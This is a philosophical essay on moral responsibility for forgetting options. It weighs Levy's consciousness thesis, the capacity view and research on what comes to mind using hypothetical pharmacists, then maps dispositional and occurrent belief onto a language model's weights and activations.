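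The Stanford Encyclopedia's summary mentions only the retrieval condition, but Caruso quotes both that and the online condition. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, report two examples Levy uses to defend them. In one, a woman forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. As she dresses, she picks a necklace because her husband gave it to her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date is guiding her choice, so it is online. But she has presumably seen her husband, the calendar and the wedding photographs all week without remembering, so she can't retrieve it easily, and Levy doesn't think the necklace makes her responsible for forgetting. In the other example, she would have remembered at home, as she always does, but she is travelling somewhere remote and nothing reminds her. Retrieval would be easy, but the information isn't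 online, and Levy thinks we would be more inclined to excuse her.

Levy also gives a direct reason for the online condition. People sometimes find out what they think by asking themselves a question and noticing what they are inclined to say. If the information begins to guide them only after they do this, Levy says, it wasn't personally available beforehand. Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, replies that this is a reason to exclude roundabout ways of retrieving information, but it doesn't follow that information must already be guiding behaviour for its retrieval to count as easy.

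Because of the online condition, Levy gave up something, but less than it first seems. Suppose a pharmacist raises her voice because the customer is hard of hearing. She may not be thinking about his hearing, but her belief about it affects how she speaks, and she would mention it at once if asked why she was shouting. Her belief is personally available without being occurrent. Levy calls online information "occurrent", which is slightly confusing, but he means that it shapes behaviour or thought, and a belief can do that without the person thinking about it.

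### Kenneth Parks and the global workspace

Levy uses "consciousness" to mean something close to what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. He isn't concerned with what experiences feel like. He relies on the global workspace theory to explain why this kind of consciousness matters for blame. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a theory of the brain.

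According to this theory, the mind contains many specialised systems, and much of the information in one never reaches the rest. When attention raises a piece of information above a certain threshold, the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, including those for planning, decision, speech, long-term memory and emotion. Information is conscious when it is broadcast this way. Levy thinks the function of consciousness is to integrate information. For example, a pharmacist who becomes conscious that a dose is too high can connect that fact with the patient's age, the doctor's habits and her own fear of causing harm.

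Levy uses the case of Kenneth Parks to illustrate what happens without broadcasting. Early on 24 May 1987, Parks, a Canadian who had fallen asleep at home, got up, put on his shoes and jacket and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house. There he strangled his father-in-law into unconsciousness and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He then drove to a police station, told the officers he thought he had killed people, and only then seemed to notice the deep cuts in his hands. Parks and many of his relatives had a history of sleepwalking, and two overnight recordings showed that his sleep was abnormal. He had got on very well with his parents-in-law. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

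Levy thinks Parks could drive so far in that state because he was following action scripts, which are chains of practised movements that run to completion once something sets them off. Changing gear is a simple example. In a more elaborate one, a patient who had taken the sleeping drug zolpidem got out of bed, logged on and sent three emails in six minutes inviting friends for dinner and drinks, and remembered nothing afterwards. A driver learns the script on roads, so it can adjust to bends but not to things outside what the driver has practised, and Parks did not respond when his mother-in-law begged him to stop.

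Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, add that people seem to need consciousness to learn such scripts. Learning a skill engages much larger areas of the cortex than performing it after practice. They suggest that people may therefore be indirectly responsible for some of what they do when following scripts.

### From broadcasting to blame

Levy builds two arguments on this account, one for each of the main families of theories about responsibility. The first is for philosophers who think that people are responsible for acts that express who they are:

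1. An act expresses an agent's own evaluative stance only if the facts that make it good or bad have interacted with a broad range of her values, beliefs and commitments.
2. Only broadcast information interacts with such a broad range.
3. So an act expresses her evaluative stance only if she is conscious of those facts.

The second argument is for philosophers who think responsibility requires control. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that an agent has enough control if the process that produces her act recognises reasons, including moral ones, in a regular and understandable pattern, and would sometimes lead her to act differently because of them. Levy concedes that some reason might have stopped Parks, but a script isn't regularly receptive to reasons, and he thinks only broadcasting makes a process receptive enough.

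Levy applies both arguments to people who are awake. Uhlmann and Cohen asked participants to rate a man and a woman for the job of police chief, describing one as streetwise and the other as well educated. Whichever description the man had, participants rated him better qualified and treated his strength as more important for the job. They were conscious of a plausible criterion but, Levy assumes, not of the bias that had led them to choose it. They could compare the criterion, but not the bias, with their other beliefs and values, so Levy excuses them from direct responsibility for the sexism of their choice.

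The Parks case gives the thesis less support than it seems to. King and Carruthers, who deny that consciousness is necessary for responsibility, point out that sleepwalking occurs in the deepest phases of non-REM sleep, when most of the cortex is inactive, including the areas for making decisions and most of those for evaluation. Parks may therefore have an excuse because his values and his capacity to decide were inactive. Since he lacked both consciousness and evaluation, his case can't show which of them blame requires.

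King and Carruthers argue that some evaluation takes place before information becomes conscious. People direct some of their attention according to their goals. A second network compares unattended sights, sounds and memories with their goals and values, and draws attention to anything important enough. This is why someone absorbed in conversation at a party notices their own name across the room. Perhaps the date on the calendar did activate the woman's knowledge of her anniversary, but the network ranked it below the plans with her friends. Her husband might then be right to say that she forgot because she didn't care enough.

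Levy gives a general reply in *The importance of awareness*. He argues that we should identify an agent's values with attitudes she is conscious of, so an unconscious ranking would not be her judgment in the relevant sense. Garrett objects that Levy treats this almost as a premise when it is one of the main things he has to establish. Garrett digests his dinner unconsciously, but he is still the one digesting it. The comparison isn't entirely helpful, since nobody is to blame for their digestion, but Garrett is right that Levy can't assume the point.

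King and Carruthers accept that a lapse need not reveal a lack of concern. They agree that a hectic week at work could excuse the woman in a way that absorption in a fantasy football league could not. They also accept that conscious reflection brings in a wider range of a person's attitudes, and that in most real cases nobody knows which memories became active, which makes their view difficult to apply to a particular person. Their view is still a serious challenge to Levy's claim that unconscious processes can't express what someone values.

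The science behind Levy's second premise is also disputed. Hatcher cites Chandra Sripada's argument that flexible responses to reasons don't require such broad integration, and work by Liad Mudrik and colleagues that challenges the claim that integration requires consciousness.

### Influences the agent doesn't notice

Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, accepts the consciousness thesis but objects that Levy excuses too few people. They disagree about people who know what they are doing but not what is influencing them. In one experiment, trainee ministers on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, groaning. Of those the researchers had told to hurry, 10 per cent stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those under no time pressure. Levy thinks those who walked past can still be responsible,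 because they were aware of the nature of what they were doing.

Caruso replies with experiments in which, he thinks, people are not aware of it. In one, participants unscrambled sentences containing words related to rudeness, politeness or neither, and then found the experimenter talking to someone else. In the rudeness group, 67 per cent interrupted, compared with 38 per cent in the neutral group and 16 per cent in the politeness group. None of them suspected that the words had affected them. Caruso infers that they probably had some invented reason in mind for interrupting and weren't conscious of being rude, which would put them in the same position as the participants who rated the police chiefs.

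But the interviews showed only that participants didn't know what had influenced them. They may still have known that they were interrupting. An interruption is rude because of its effect on the people talking, and the word puzzle isn't part of that effect. King and Carruthers also note that researchers disagree about the nature and extent of such situational effects. Levy's position seems stronger, as long as he requires awareness of what makes an act bad and not of everything that caused it. The same distinction applies to options. If Beth fails to think of the call because the radio is playing, she might be excused because the call didn't come to mind, not because she was unaware of the radio's effect.

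### Extending the test to options

Levy designed his 2014 test for the facts that give an act its moral significance. There are two ways to extend it to the options an agent passes up.

One is to count the option among those facts. Risking a bleed is worse when a phone call would remove the risk than when the only other choice is to send the patient home with nothing, so the possibility of calling helps make the act bad. But the consciousness thesis requires awareness of only some of the facts that make an act bad. All four pharmacists are worried about bleeding, so they would probably all meet this requirement, whatever they knew about calling.

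The other way is to keep the separate requirement from *Hard Luck*, that the agent must believe an alternative is open to her, and ask whether that belief is personally available. The epistemic condition may include both kinds of belief, so it is natural to try the same test on both. But this combines claims from two books, and Levy might not accept it.

The online condition then causes a problem, because an option that never occurs to someone seldom guides what she does. Beth's stored belief about calling the doctor has no effect on her, so by Levy's full definition the call isn't personally available to her. She therefore has an excuse, much as she did when Levy required occurrent belief.

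An example from Hatcher suggests that even Anne may have one. It builds on Levy's case of a man who steals a bag from someone he takes to be a poor widow. She is in fact rich and has thrown the bag away, but the thief, whom Hatcher calls Zac, may still be blameworthy because of what he believes. Hatcher adds that Zac's real motive is an unconscious wish to impress his dead father, who admired boldness. His belief that the widow is poor doesn't move him to take the bag and, if anything, makes taking it harder. So nothing he is conscious of guides his behaviour, and Levy would have to excuse him, which seems wrong.

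Levy could answer that a thought that makes Zac hesitate is shaping his thinking, since Levy sometimes describes online information as shaping "behavior or cognition". That answer would also cover Anne, who looks at the telephone and has to decide against using it. But it wouldn't cover a thief who knows that the widow is poor and doesn't care, or a pharmacist who knows that she could ring and is unmoved by the thought. Their awareness makes no difference to them, and most people would blame them more for that.

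For options, then, it is better to drop the online condition and keep easy retrieval. On this version, an option is personally available to someone if she could easily and effortlessly bring it to mind for use in her reasoning, whether or not it is affecting her yet. But Levy's two arguments don't support this version. He thinks that information meeting both of his conditions is in fact broadcast, whereas an option that an agent has yet to retrieve has not been broadcast.

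The test also draws support from Timmerman and Clancy (2015), who suggest in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy* that the potential for broadcasting is sometimes enough. If someone would have brought an attitude to mind and revised it had he cared more about equality, then leaving it alone may reflect his values, and his ability to bring it to mind may give him enough control over it. A similar point holds for options, since Beth could have brought the call to mind just by looking for alternatives. Levy may not agree that this makes it reasonable to expect her to think of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued in 2017 that people don't control the capacities involved in recalling or noticing something, so whether they do is a matter of chance and can't ground reasonable expectations. That objection would be good if recall were as unpredictable as a coin toss,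 but it is weaker when almost any reminder would work.

Hatcher instead proposes that people can be blameworthy only for what they do because of, or in spite of, a reason they are conscious of. They are conscious of a reason in this sense only if they can already reason with it, without any change in their minds. Beth would first have to remember the call, so she isn't conscious of it in this sense. But Hatcher can still blame her for something else. Suppose a woman shuts her dog in a car on a hot day, then gets caught up in a long dispute at her children's school and forgets it. She knew about the dog and the heat when she closed the door, and in spite of those reasons she didn't arrange her attention so that she would remember. Similarly, Beth is conscious of the danger of bleeding, and in spite of it she doesn't stop to look for a safer course.

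Carla stops to look, so she can't be at fault for failing to. Dina, like Beth, doesn't stop to look, so Hatcher's requirement allows her to be blamed for this even though she never learned about the call. This result is sensible if looking would have led her to the number on the prescription, but harsh if her training had ruled out the idea.

Hatcher argues that only persons can be blameworthy, that persons differ from other things in being able to reason, and that blameworthy acts must therefore involve reasons available to the person's reasoning. The last step is doubtful, because blameworthiness may require being a person without requiring that every blameworthy act use an ability unique to persons.

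### Which cues count

Whether an option is easy to retrieve depends on the reminders one allows. Several things might prompt a pharmacist on Friday evening:

- the telephone rings;
- a colleague asks whether she is sure about the prescription;
- she asks herself what else she could do;
- the colleague asks whether there is anyone she could check with;
- the colleague asks why she doesn't ring the doctor.

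The last is a leading question, which Levy has good reason to exclude, since it could work even on Dina, who has nothing stored to retrieve. The one before it gives away about half the answer. The first three look ordinary enough, and the pharmacist can supply the third herself.

Levy requires only that a large range of such cues would work, not all of them. This matters because the odd prescription in Beth's hand is itself a cue, and a strong one for someone who has rung doctors about dozens like it, yet it fails. If one failure were enough to show that retrieval was difficult, nobody who forgot something in the presence of a reminder could pass the test. The woman with the necklace is different because a week of reminders had no effect on her.

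The result also depends on what else is held fixed. None of the three women remembered on Friday evening, so a test that changed nothing about that evening would excuse them all. A test set on an average evening would leave out the alarm and the shouting customer, so Carla would pass as easily as Beth. Neither test can be right if the question is what others could have expected of each woman at the time. The sensible test keeps the evening as it was, including the noise and the strain, and adds one ordinary cue at a time.

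The word "effortlessly" probably makes Levy's definition too strict. If Beth needed twenty seconds of thought to come up with the call, retrieving it would have taken some effort, but we could reasonably expect that much of her with the shop quiet and a patient at risk of bleeding. A paramedic whose patient has stopped breathing doesn't have twenty seconds. How much effort we can expect presumably depends on the time available and on what is at stake, and Levy's definition includes neither.

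### Beth and Carla

Beth passes the test of easy retrieval, since a ringing telephone would be enough to remind her. But the telephone didn't ring, so she is a little like the woman who forgot her anniversary in the wilderness. If a lack of reminders excuses that woman, it might seem to excuse Beth too.

But the traveller had no sign that anything needed her attention, whereas Beth's worry about the dose gave her a reason to look for alternatives. For King and Carruthers, it would also matter whether the prescription activated Beth's memory of earlier calls. If it did, but her attention went to thoughts of the weekend instead, they could take this as some evidence that she cared too little about the patient. If the memory never became active, they would agree that her failure to attend to it reflects no judgment about its importance.

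Carla fails the test, although she knows as much as Beth. She asked herself the right question but couldn't think of an answer. With the customer shouting, she might not have noticed a ringing telephone, and a colleague who asked whether she was sure would only have prompted her to do what she was already doing. Perhaps "Is there anyone you could check with?" would have worked, but if she needed a question that pointed, the option of calling was not easy for her to retrieve. She remembered it later at home, but that doesn't show she could have retrieved it during the shouting.

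## When a known option does not come to mind

Beth and Carla both knew they could ring the doctor, but neither thought of it when it mattered. Knowing why some options come to mind and others don't helps us work out how this affects blame. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* defines options as mental representations of things one might do. By that definition, ringing the doctor wasn't one of Beth's options on Friday evening, even though she could have phoned at any moment.

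People overlook many of the options available to them. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* describes a study by Gettys and colleagues in which undergraduates working alone thought of only about half of the useful actions for a realistic problem.

### What people think of first

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, asked people about 40 everyday quantities, such as the number of hours of television a person might watch in a day. One group of 100 people estimated either the average amount or the ideal amount. Another 100 gave the first number that came to mind, within five seconds if possible. For 26 of the 40 quantities, that number lay between the average and the ideal, about twice as often as expected by chance. The average influenced the answers much more than the ideal did, but the ideal also had some independent influence.

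Their second experiment used an invented hobby called flubbing, so that nobody could have prior opinions about it. Each of 400 participants saw how many minutes 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Some learned that doctors recommended as much flubbing as possible, and others that more than a few minutes a week was dangerous. The first amount that came to mind averaged 60 minutes in the healthy version and 34 in the dangerous one, although both groups had seen the same amounts. When participants estimated the average they had seen, the gap was much smaller, at 49 and 41 minutes.

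Bear and colleagues compared two ways in which frequency and goodness might combine. If the two simply add up, a very common option could come to mind however bad it is. If they multiply, an option has to do reasonably well on both:

chance of coming to mind ∝ frequency × goodness

The full formula adds a small constant, which lets any option come to mind occasionally. Multiplying the scores for frequency and goodness fitted the participants' answers far better than adding them. If one option scores 0.6 for frequency and 0.1 for goodness, and another scores 0.3 for each, adding puts the common but bad option ahead, by 0.7 to 0.6, while multiplying puts the balanced one ahead, by 0.09 to 0.06.

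*Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, by Adam Morris, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, extends the idea from naming amounts to deciding what to do, with nine experiments on 3,972 people in the United States. Morris and colleagues conclude that people decide in two stages. First, a few options come to mind with little effort because of stored estimates of how good various options generally are. Then people work out which of those few suits the situation. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed earlier research and reached a similar view, that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable.

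An option can therefore drop out before any choice takes place. Suppose nearly all of Beth's earlier calls ended with an irritated doctor confirming the dose. Her stored estimate of the value of calling would be low, and calling might not occur to her even on the one evening when it could prevent a serious bleed. If she had thought of calling that evening, she would have seen at once that it was worth doing.

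Phillips and Fiery Cushman argued in 2017 that people also treat immoral acts as impossible by default. This is mostly useful because it saves effort. A pharmacist, for example, doesn't have to consider poisoning a rude customer and then decide against it. But it doesn't explain Beth's lapse, because the option she missed was a decent one. If anything, filtering out immoral acts should make that option more likely to come to mind.

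Some later work questions whether value has such a special role. Mills and Phillips (2023), in *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces*, suggest that people think of options through a more general process, in which the features relevant in the context guide what comes to mind. Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023) contrasts this with the older view that people think of what is typical or what they value most. It describes a test in which people imagined taking children who were frightened of large animals to a zoo, with time to see only one animal. Large, dangerous animals still came to mind first, and people settled on something cute only after a moment. Stored value could perhaps explain this too, since people generally go to zoos to see lions and elephants. On either account, the first thing that comes to mind can be quite wrong for the occasion,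 and getting past it takes a moment's thought, which Beth never gave it.

From an early age, ideals influence what comes to mind. *The development of the "first thing that comes to mind"* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2025) extended the work to children, who answered with a slider. Among four- and five-year-olds, the first answer averaged 68 when the best object was towards the high end and 23 when it was towards the low end (*Supplementary tables*). When the researchers asked for a random object instead, the averages were 65 and 45.

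If this research is roughly right, what comes to mind depends partly on luck and partly on the person. A familiar and valuable option has a good chance of occurring to someone, but on a given evening it may not. The odds depend on what she has done before and what she thinks worth doing. *Inverse option generation* asks whether people infer someone's values from an uncommon idea that occurs to her. Inferring her values seems riskier when an option fails to occur to her. Beth may have failed to think of the call because she puts little value on it, or because she was unlucky despite valuing it highly.

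### The dog in the hot van

Hatcher's example of the dog forgotten in a hot car during a dispute at school comes from George Sher's book *Who Knew?* (2009), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In Sher's version, Alessandra leaves Sheba, a border collie, in the van because picking up the children has never taken long. The dispute lasts several hours, and Alessandra returns to find Sheba unconscious from the heat.

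Sher thinks that Alessandra is to blame, and many readers will agree, but the usual grounds for blame are missing. She had no ill will toward the dog, and she did nothing obviously wrong beforehand, since she couldn't have predicted the trouble at school and leaving a dog for a couple of minutes seems harmless. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless think that people in such cases have usually neglected some earlier precaution. They may be right here, because the day was so hot and Alessandra could easily have set a reminder on her phone. The case tests theories of direct blame only if we accept Sher's assumption that Alessandra had been careful enough.

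Philosophers who require occurrent awareness must then say that Alessandra isn't blameworthy. The case is less awkward for those who accept dispositional awareness, because she still believed that Sheba was in the van and knew how to let her out. Levy's later test of easy retrieval gives a less certain result, since we don't know whether a passing remark about the weather would have reminded her of Sheba.

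Clarke's examples better separate dispositional awareness from the mere capacity for awareness. A father lets his eight-year-old son walk the family dog alone, without thinking of the several times it has behaved aggressively towards other dogs, and the dog badly bites a neighbour. A woman leaves for work without turning off a hot plate, and the fire destroys her roommates' belongings. Both had stored the relevant information. In another example, a driver on an unfamiliar route is thinking about a problem at work and never sees a stop sign. She drives through it and kills a passenger in another car. She had no belief about the sign, active or stored, so if direct blame requires dispositional awareness, she is not directly to blame for failing to stop. Clarke thinks she may be directly blameworthy, like the others.

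### Should have known and could have known

Sher, Clarke, Samuel Murray and Fernando Rudy-Hiller have defended the capacity view. They say that Alessandra can be directly blameworthy without thinking of the dog, because she could and should have remembered it. They have to explain why she should have remembered, in what sense she could have, and why the two together justify blame.

The "should" comes from ordinary duties. Alessandra has to look after Sheba, and she can't do that without remembering her. But remembering isn't an action, like checking a patient's chart. It's a state of mind that people can't bring about just by deciding to. Clarke accepts this and compares forgetting with envying a rival, which can be a moral fault without breaking any obligation to act. Forgetting may then be a fault for which the person isn't blameworthy, though she is still blameworthy for what she does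 because of it. In his 2017 defence of the view, Rudy-Hiller held that people have enough control over what they notice and remember to be blameworthy for the lapse itself.

In *Responsibility and Vigilance*, Murray bases the demand on an obligation to be vigilant, where vigilance is a disposition to become occurrently aware of considerations that give one sufficient reason to act or to refrain. How much vigilance others can demand depends on the situation. A driver needs much more of it on a narrow, crowded city street at night than on a dry, straight, empty highway in Wyoming, where a little is enough. A pharmacist who sees a dose well above the usual range presumably needs a level closer to the city driver's.

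Explaining what "could have remembered" means is harder. Sher says that a person could have remembered something if she would have remembered it in an appropriate range of other situations. Levy asks which situations belong in the range. If the range includes only afternoons with a long dispute at school, Alessandra might hardly ever remember the dog. If one situation in which she remembers is enough, almost anyone could have remembered almost anything. Clarke and Rudy-Hiller look instead at how the person has done in similar situations before. That works for Beth, who has rung doctors dozens of times, but less well for a man with an excellent memory who forgets birthdays because he doesn't care about them, or for a woman whose memory has recently begun to fail.

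Clarke adds that circumstances can stop a person from using a capacity she still has, and that they sometimes excuse her. If a meteorite had exploded in front of the driver just before the junction, we might not blame her for missing the sign. The capacity view's verdict on Carla is therefore plausible: she has the capacity to remember, but the alarm and the shouting customer interfere with it and seem to excuse her.

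It is less clear why the trouble at school doesn't excuse Alessandra in the same way. Sher assumes in his story that it wasn't overwhelming, but it absorbed her at least as much as the noise absorbed Carla, and for longer. The obvious difference is that Carla was trying to think of an alternative, while Alessandra wasn't trying to remember anything. That is a difference in effort rather than capacity, so defenders of the capacity view would need to explain why effort matters.

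The remaining question is why someone who should and could have known better deserves blame. When a person knowingly does wrong, she has taken the wrongness into account, so it is clear how the wrong is hers. Murray notes that "you should have known" provides no such link and seems only to explain one failure by another. Sher answers that the forgetting must come from features that make the agent the person she is. Alessandra forgets because she is devoted to her children and anxious about conflict, so in blaming her we respond to her as a whole person. But it seems odd that a good trait like devotion to her children should help make her blameworthy. Levy agrees with Sher that a blameworthy act must originate in the agent, but denies that this is enough. Angela Smith objects that a merely causal connection doesn't link the lapse to anything the agent judges or values.

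Clarke's simpler answer is to ask what excuse someone has if she could reasonably have been expected to realise that her conduct was wrong and was able to act differently. Zimmerman would say her excuse is that she didn't realise it was wrong. Clarke replies that this claim needs an argument.

In Zimmerman's example, Sam walks past a department store, not knowing that its next customer will be the millionth and will win a prize. He could have gone in and won it, but it would be unfair of his wife to blame him. Zimmerman explains this by saying that people are directly responsible for failing to do something only if they are aware that they can do it. Clarke changes the story so that Sam and his wife have read about the prize in the morning paper, which said that a sign would go up in the window when the store was one customer short of a million. Sam sees the sign, doesn't make the connection,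 and walks on. He is still unaware that he could win the prize, but now his wife has grounds for complaint. So in the original story, Sam may be excused because he had no evidence of the prize, not because he was unaware of it.

In Audi's terms, Sam in Clarke's version has only a disposition to believe that he could win by walking in. He has all the information he needs to form the belief but hasn't formed it. If his wife is justified in blaming him, direct blame doesn't require even dispositional awareness of the option. The case doesn't prove this, because Sam wrongs nobody by missing a prize, and his wife's annoyance need not be moral blame. The case would be more persuasive with Dina in Sam's place, looking at a dangerous dose with the surgery's phone number printed above it.

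### Whether remembering is a matter of chance

Levy objected to the capacity view in 2017, arguing that recall is a matter of chance and so can't ground reasonable expectations. He says Clarke's driver can't use a reasoning procedure to exercise her power to pay attention.

Clarke answers that she can. She is capable of realising that her attention has slipped, and once she does, she can return her attention to the road for a good reason. She will then see the sign and can stop for a good reason too. So asking her to stop isn't asking her to act irrationally or by a fluke.

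This only moves the difficulty back a step. The driver can't reason her way to realising that her attention has slipped, because she would already have to be thinking about her attention to begin. Levy can say that whether she realises it is also a matter of chance. Clarke regards noticing and remembering as powers people have, not things that merely happen to them. That is a fair description, but it doesn't give the driver anything to reason from.

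The research on what comes to mind suggests that Levy is right about chance but draws too strong a conclusion from it. The probability of remembering can be very high, and it depends on the person's experience and values. If one pharmacist almost always thinks to query a doubtful dose and another seldom does, the difference between them isn't luck, or at least not luck on that particular evening.

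Levy could reply that a high probability supports only a prediction, as when we expect a reliable kettle to boil but don't hold it to a standard. Blame requires expecting something of a person, and Levy thinks this makes sense only when the person can meet the expectation by reasoning. That seems right about Alessandra, provided that nothing in her mind that afternoon had any bearing on the dog. Beth can reason from her worry about the dose, so the objection is much weaker in her case.

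### Requiring a stored belief

A middle position accepts much of the capacity view but still requires awareness. On this position, Alessandra is directly blameworthy because she had a stored belief about the dog and a fair opportunity to bring it to mind. People who never had such a belief can be blameworthy only because of something they did earlier. The position keeps most of the examples that made the capacity view attractive, because nearly all of them involve something the person already knew. In another of Clarke's stories, which Murray quotes, a man has stored the information that he promised his wife to buy milk on the way home, but he drives past the shop while thinking about a paper he is writing on omissions.

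The middle position also avoids blaming people for information that never reached them. Suppose a notice recalling a batch of tablets is at the bottom of a pharmacy's pile of post. The pharmacist works through the pile at a sensible pace. She often starts from the bottom, but today she starts from the top, and she hands over a box from the recalled batch before she reaches the notice. She had the capacity and the opportunity to find out about the recall, and her job requires her to know about recalls, so the capacity view seems to make her blameworthy, though she looks merely unlucky. Its defenders could reply that it wasn't reasonable to expect her to have read the notice by then, but they would have to explain why not, since she could easily have started from the bottom.

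A drawback of the middle position is that the driver who misses the stop sign isn't directly blameworthy for failing to stop. A philosopher who takes this position has to blame her instead for letting her attention wander earlier, when she knew that driving requires attention. This is plausible if she noticed her attention wandering. If she didn't, the same question arises about whether she is blameworthy for letting it wander.

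The middle position also needs an explanation of why we can expect Alessandra to think of the dog when nothing prompts her. One suggestion is that some things are obvious to people even when they aren't thinking of them. Anyone in charge of a dog knows that it needs some attention and would say "of course" if asked. Because this was obvious to Alessandra, we could expect her to pay enough attention even while she was arguing with the school. But "enough" here means enough to remember the dog, barring some extraordinary disruption. Since she forgot, she must have paid too little, so the standard can't distinguish a careless lapse from an unlucky one.

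Rudy-Hiller came to share this kind of doubt and gave up the capacity view in 2019. He argued that people are entitled to trust their memories without special effort until experience gives them reason to think they might forget, and that before then they are blameless for such lapses, however bad the results. Alessandra has never had a long delay at school, so she would probably be excused. The view is humane, but it seems to excuse everyone's first lapse of each kind, even a disastrous one. Beth may not be excused, because an alarming dose is itself a warning to check.

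### What people think about forgetting

Much of this argument depends on the judgment that Alessandra is blameworthy. Psychologists and philosophers have begun to study how people make such judgments.

In *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi gave 1,070 people a short story in which a person with a broken leg boards a full train on crutches and someone remains seated. The seated person is "Alex" in some versions and "you" in others, and is either awake or asleep. Each participant read one version and rated one of three statements: that the seated person ought to give up the seat, is worthy of blame for not doing so, or is worthy of forgiveness.

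Most participants thought that the person ought to give up the seat, even if that person was asleep. But they tended to blame those who were awake and not those who were asleep, and they were more willing to forgive the sleepers. Blame did not differ by whether the story was about Alex or "you". So people seem able to think that someone failed to do what they ought to and still withhold blame because the person didn't know.

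The study provides little evidence about Beth or Alessandra, however. The sleeper hasn't forgotten anything, because he never learned that someone on crutches had got on. He also can't offer his seat while asleep, so participants may have excused him because he was unable to act, not because he was unaware. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues reply that in other studies, people were willing to say that someone ought to do what they can't do. That helps explain why participants thought the sleeper ought to give up the seat, but not why they didn't blame him.

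Levy and Matthew Talbert have argued that judgments about cases like Alessandra's are unreliable. In their view, people see a terrible result, infer that the person can't have cared enough, and blame her for that. If they are right, anyone who blames Alessandra is relying on a false belief, because in Sher's story she does care about the dog. But evidence from Murray and others (2019), reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that people assign responsibility for forgetting mainly because the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and that her level of concern matters less.

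This finding weakens Levy and Talbert's explanation and fits the capacity view, which requires a fair opportunity. It fits the middle position equally well, because anyone who forgets information must once have had it. It fits Levy's test of easy retrieval, which also depends on how easily the person could have remembered. If a theory should match ordinary judgment, the finding counts against requiring occurrent awareness, but it doesn't show which of the alternatives is right.

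Philosophers also disagree about how much ordinary judgment should count. Sher and Clarke think that a theory of blame should fit ordinary judgment as far as possible. Levy calls this methodological conservatism and rejects it. Zimmerman already admits that his theory conflicts with how people blame, so he would learn nothing new from a survey in which nearly everyone blamed Beth. Researchers can use surveys to correct a philosopher who says that everybody finds a certain excuse natural, or to expose a judgment that depends on a factual mistake, but not to show that it is fair to blame a person who didn't think of the telephone.

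Researchers could do more to separate the theories that try to respect ordinary judgment. They could give some people a story like Beth's, in which the pharmacist has the option stored in memory, and others a story like Dina's, in which the pharmacist has never learned of the option but could work it out in seconds from the number on the prescription. If people blamed the two equally, the capacity view would fit their judgments better than any view that requires a stored belief.

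## Where a language model holds its knowledge of options

The stories about the four pharmacists stipulate what each woman had stored and what crossed her mind, because nobody could have observed Beth's thoughts on Friday evening. Researchers can observe at least part of what happens inside a language model, and several philosophers have suggested where in the model occurrent and dispositional awareness would be.

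### Weights for stored, activations for active

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggested that a model's weights hold its dispositional representations and its activations hold the occurrent ones while it responds to a prompt. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same distinction. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, reaches the same view based on how models work. For example, a model's weights connect Michael Jordan with basketball even when the model isn't processing anything about him.

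All three make the suggestion briefly. Goldstein and Levinstein put it in a footnote, Chalmers introduces it with "roughly speaking", and Beckmann leaves careful examination to later work. None of them applies it to an agent's options.

In a footnote, Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that a state is a belief only if its holder can revise it in response to strong evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so they seem to fail this test, but its activations change when a user corrects it. If Helton is right, a model could have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones, only fixed representations that guide what it does. Anyone who bases blame on dispositional awareness would then have trouble applying that standard to models.

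But the difference from people may be smaller than it looks. If an agent's instructions state that the surgery's line is down tonight, a capable model will stop proposing a call, although its weights still link odd prescriptions with calling the doctor. Similarly, Beth would give up the idea of ringing tonight but still believe that pharmacists can ring doctors.

### From text to the next word

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At the start, the vector for "dose" carries information about that word alone. The vector then passes through many layers, each of which adds something to it. Beckmann compares the vector to a panel of sliders, each recording how strongly some feature is present.

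Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. For each position i, the model computes a query vector q, and it compares this with a key vector k from every position j up to and including i:

share of attention from i to j = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The dot multiplies two vectors into a single score, d is the number of entries in each vector, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Position i then receives information from each position j in proportion to j's share. The vector for "it" can therefore carry information about the patient mentioned two sentences earlier.

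The feedforward layer works on one position at a time. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) both describe it as a kind of memory. Leaving out a constant at the end, its output for the current state x is:

FF(x) = Σₙ f(x · pₙ + bₙ) vₙ

Each p is a stored pattern, b is a constant that sets how good a match p needs, and v is what the model has learned to associate with p. The function f suppresses weak matches, in the simplest case by turning negative numbers into zero. Researchers also call p and v keys and values, but p and v are part of the model's weights, whereas the model computes the keys and values in attention afresh from each text. A layer typically has about four times as many stored patterns as the state has numbers.

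In Beckmann's simplified example, a model completes the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where a feedforward layer detects the combination and adds information that the weights associate with it, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Attention then carries this information to the last position. After the final layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

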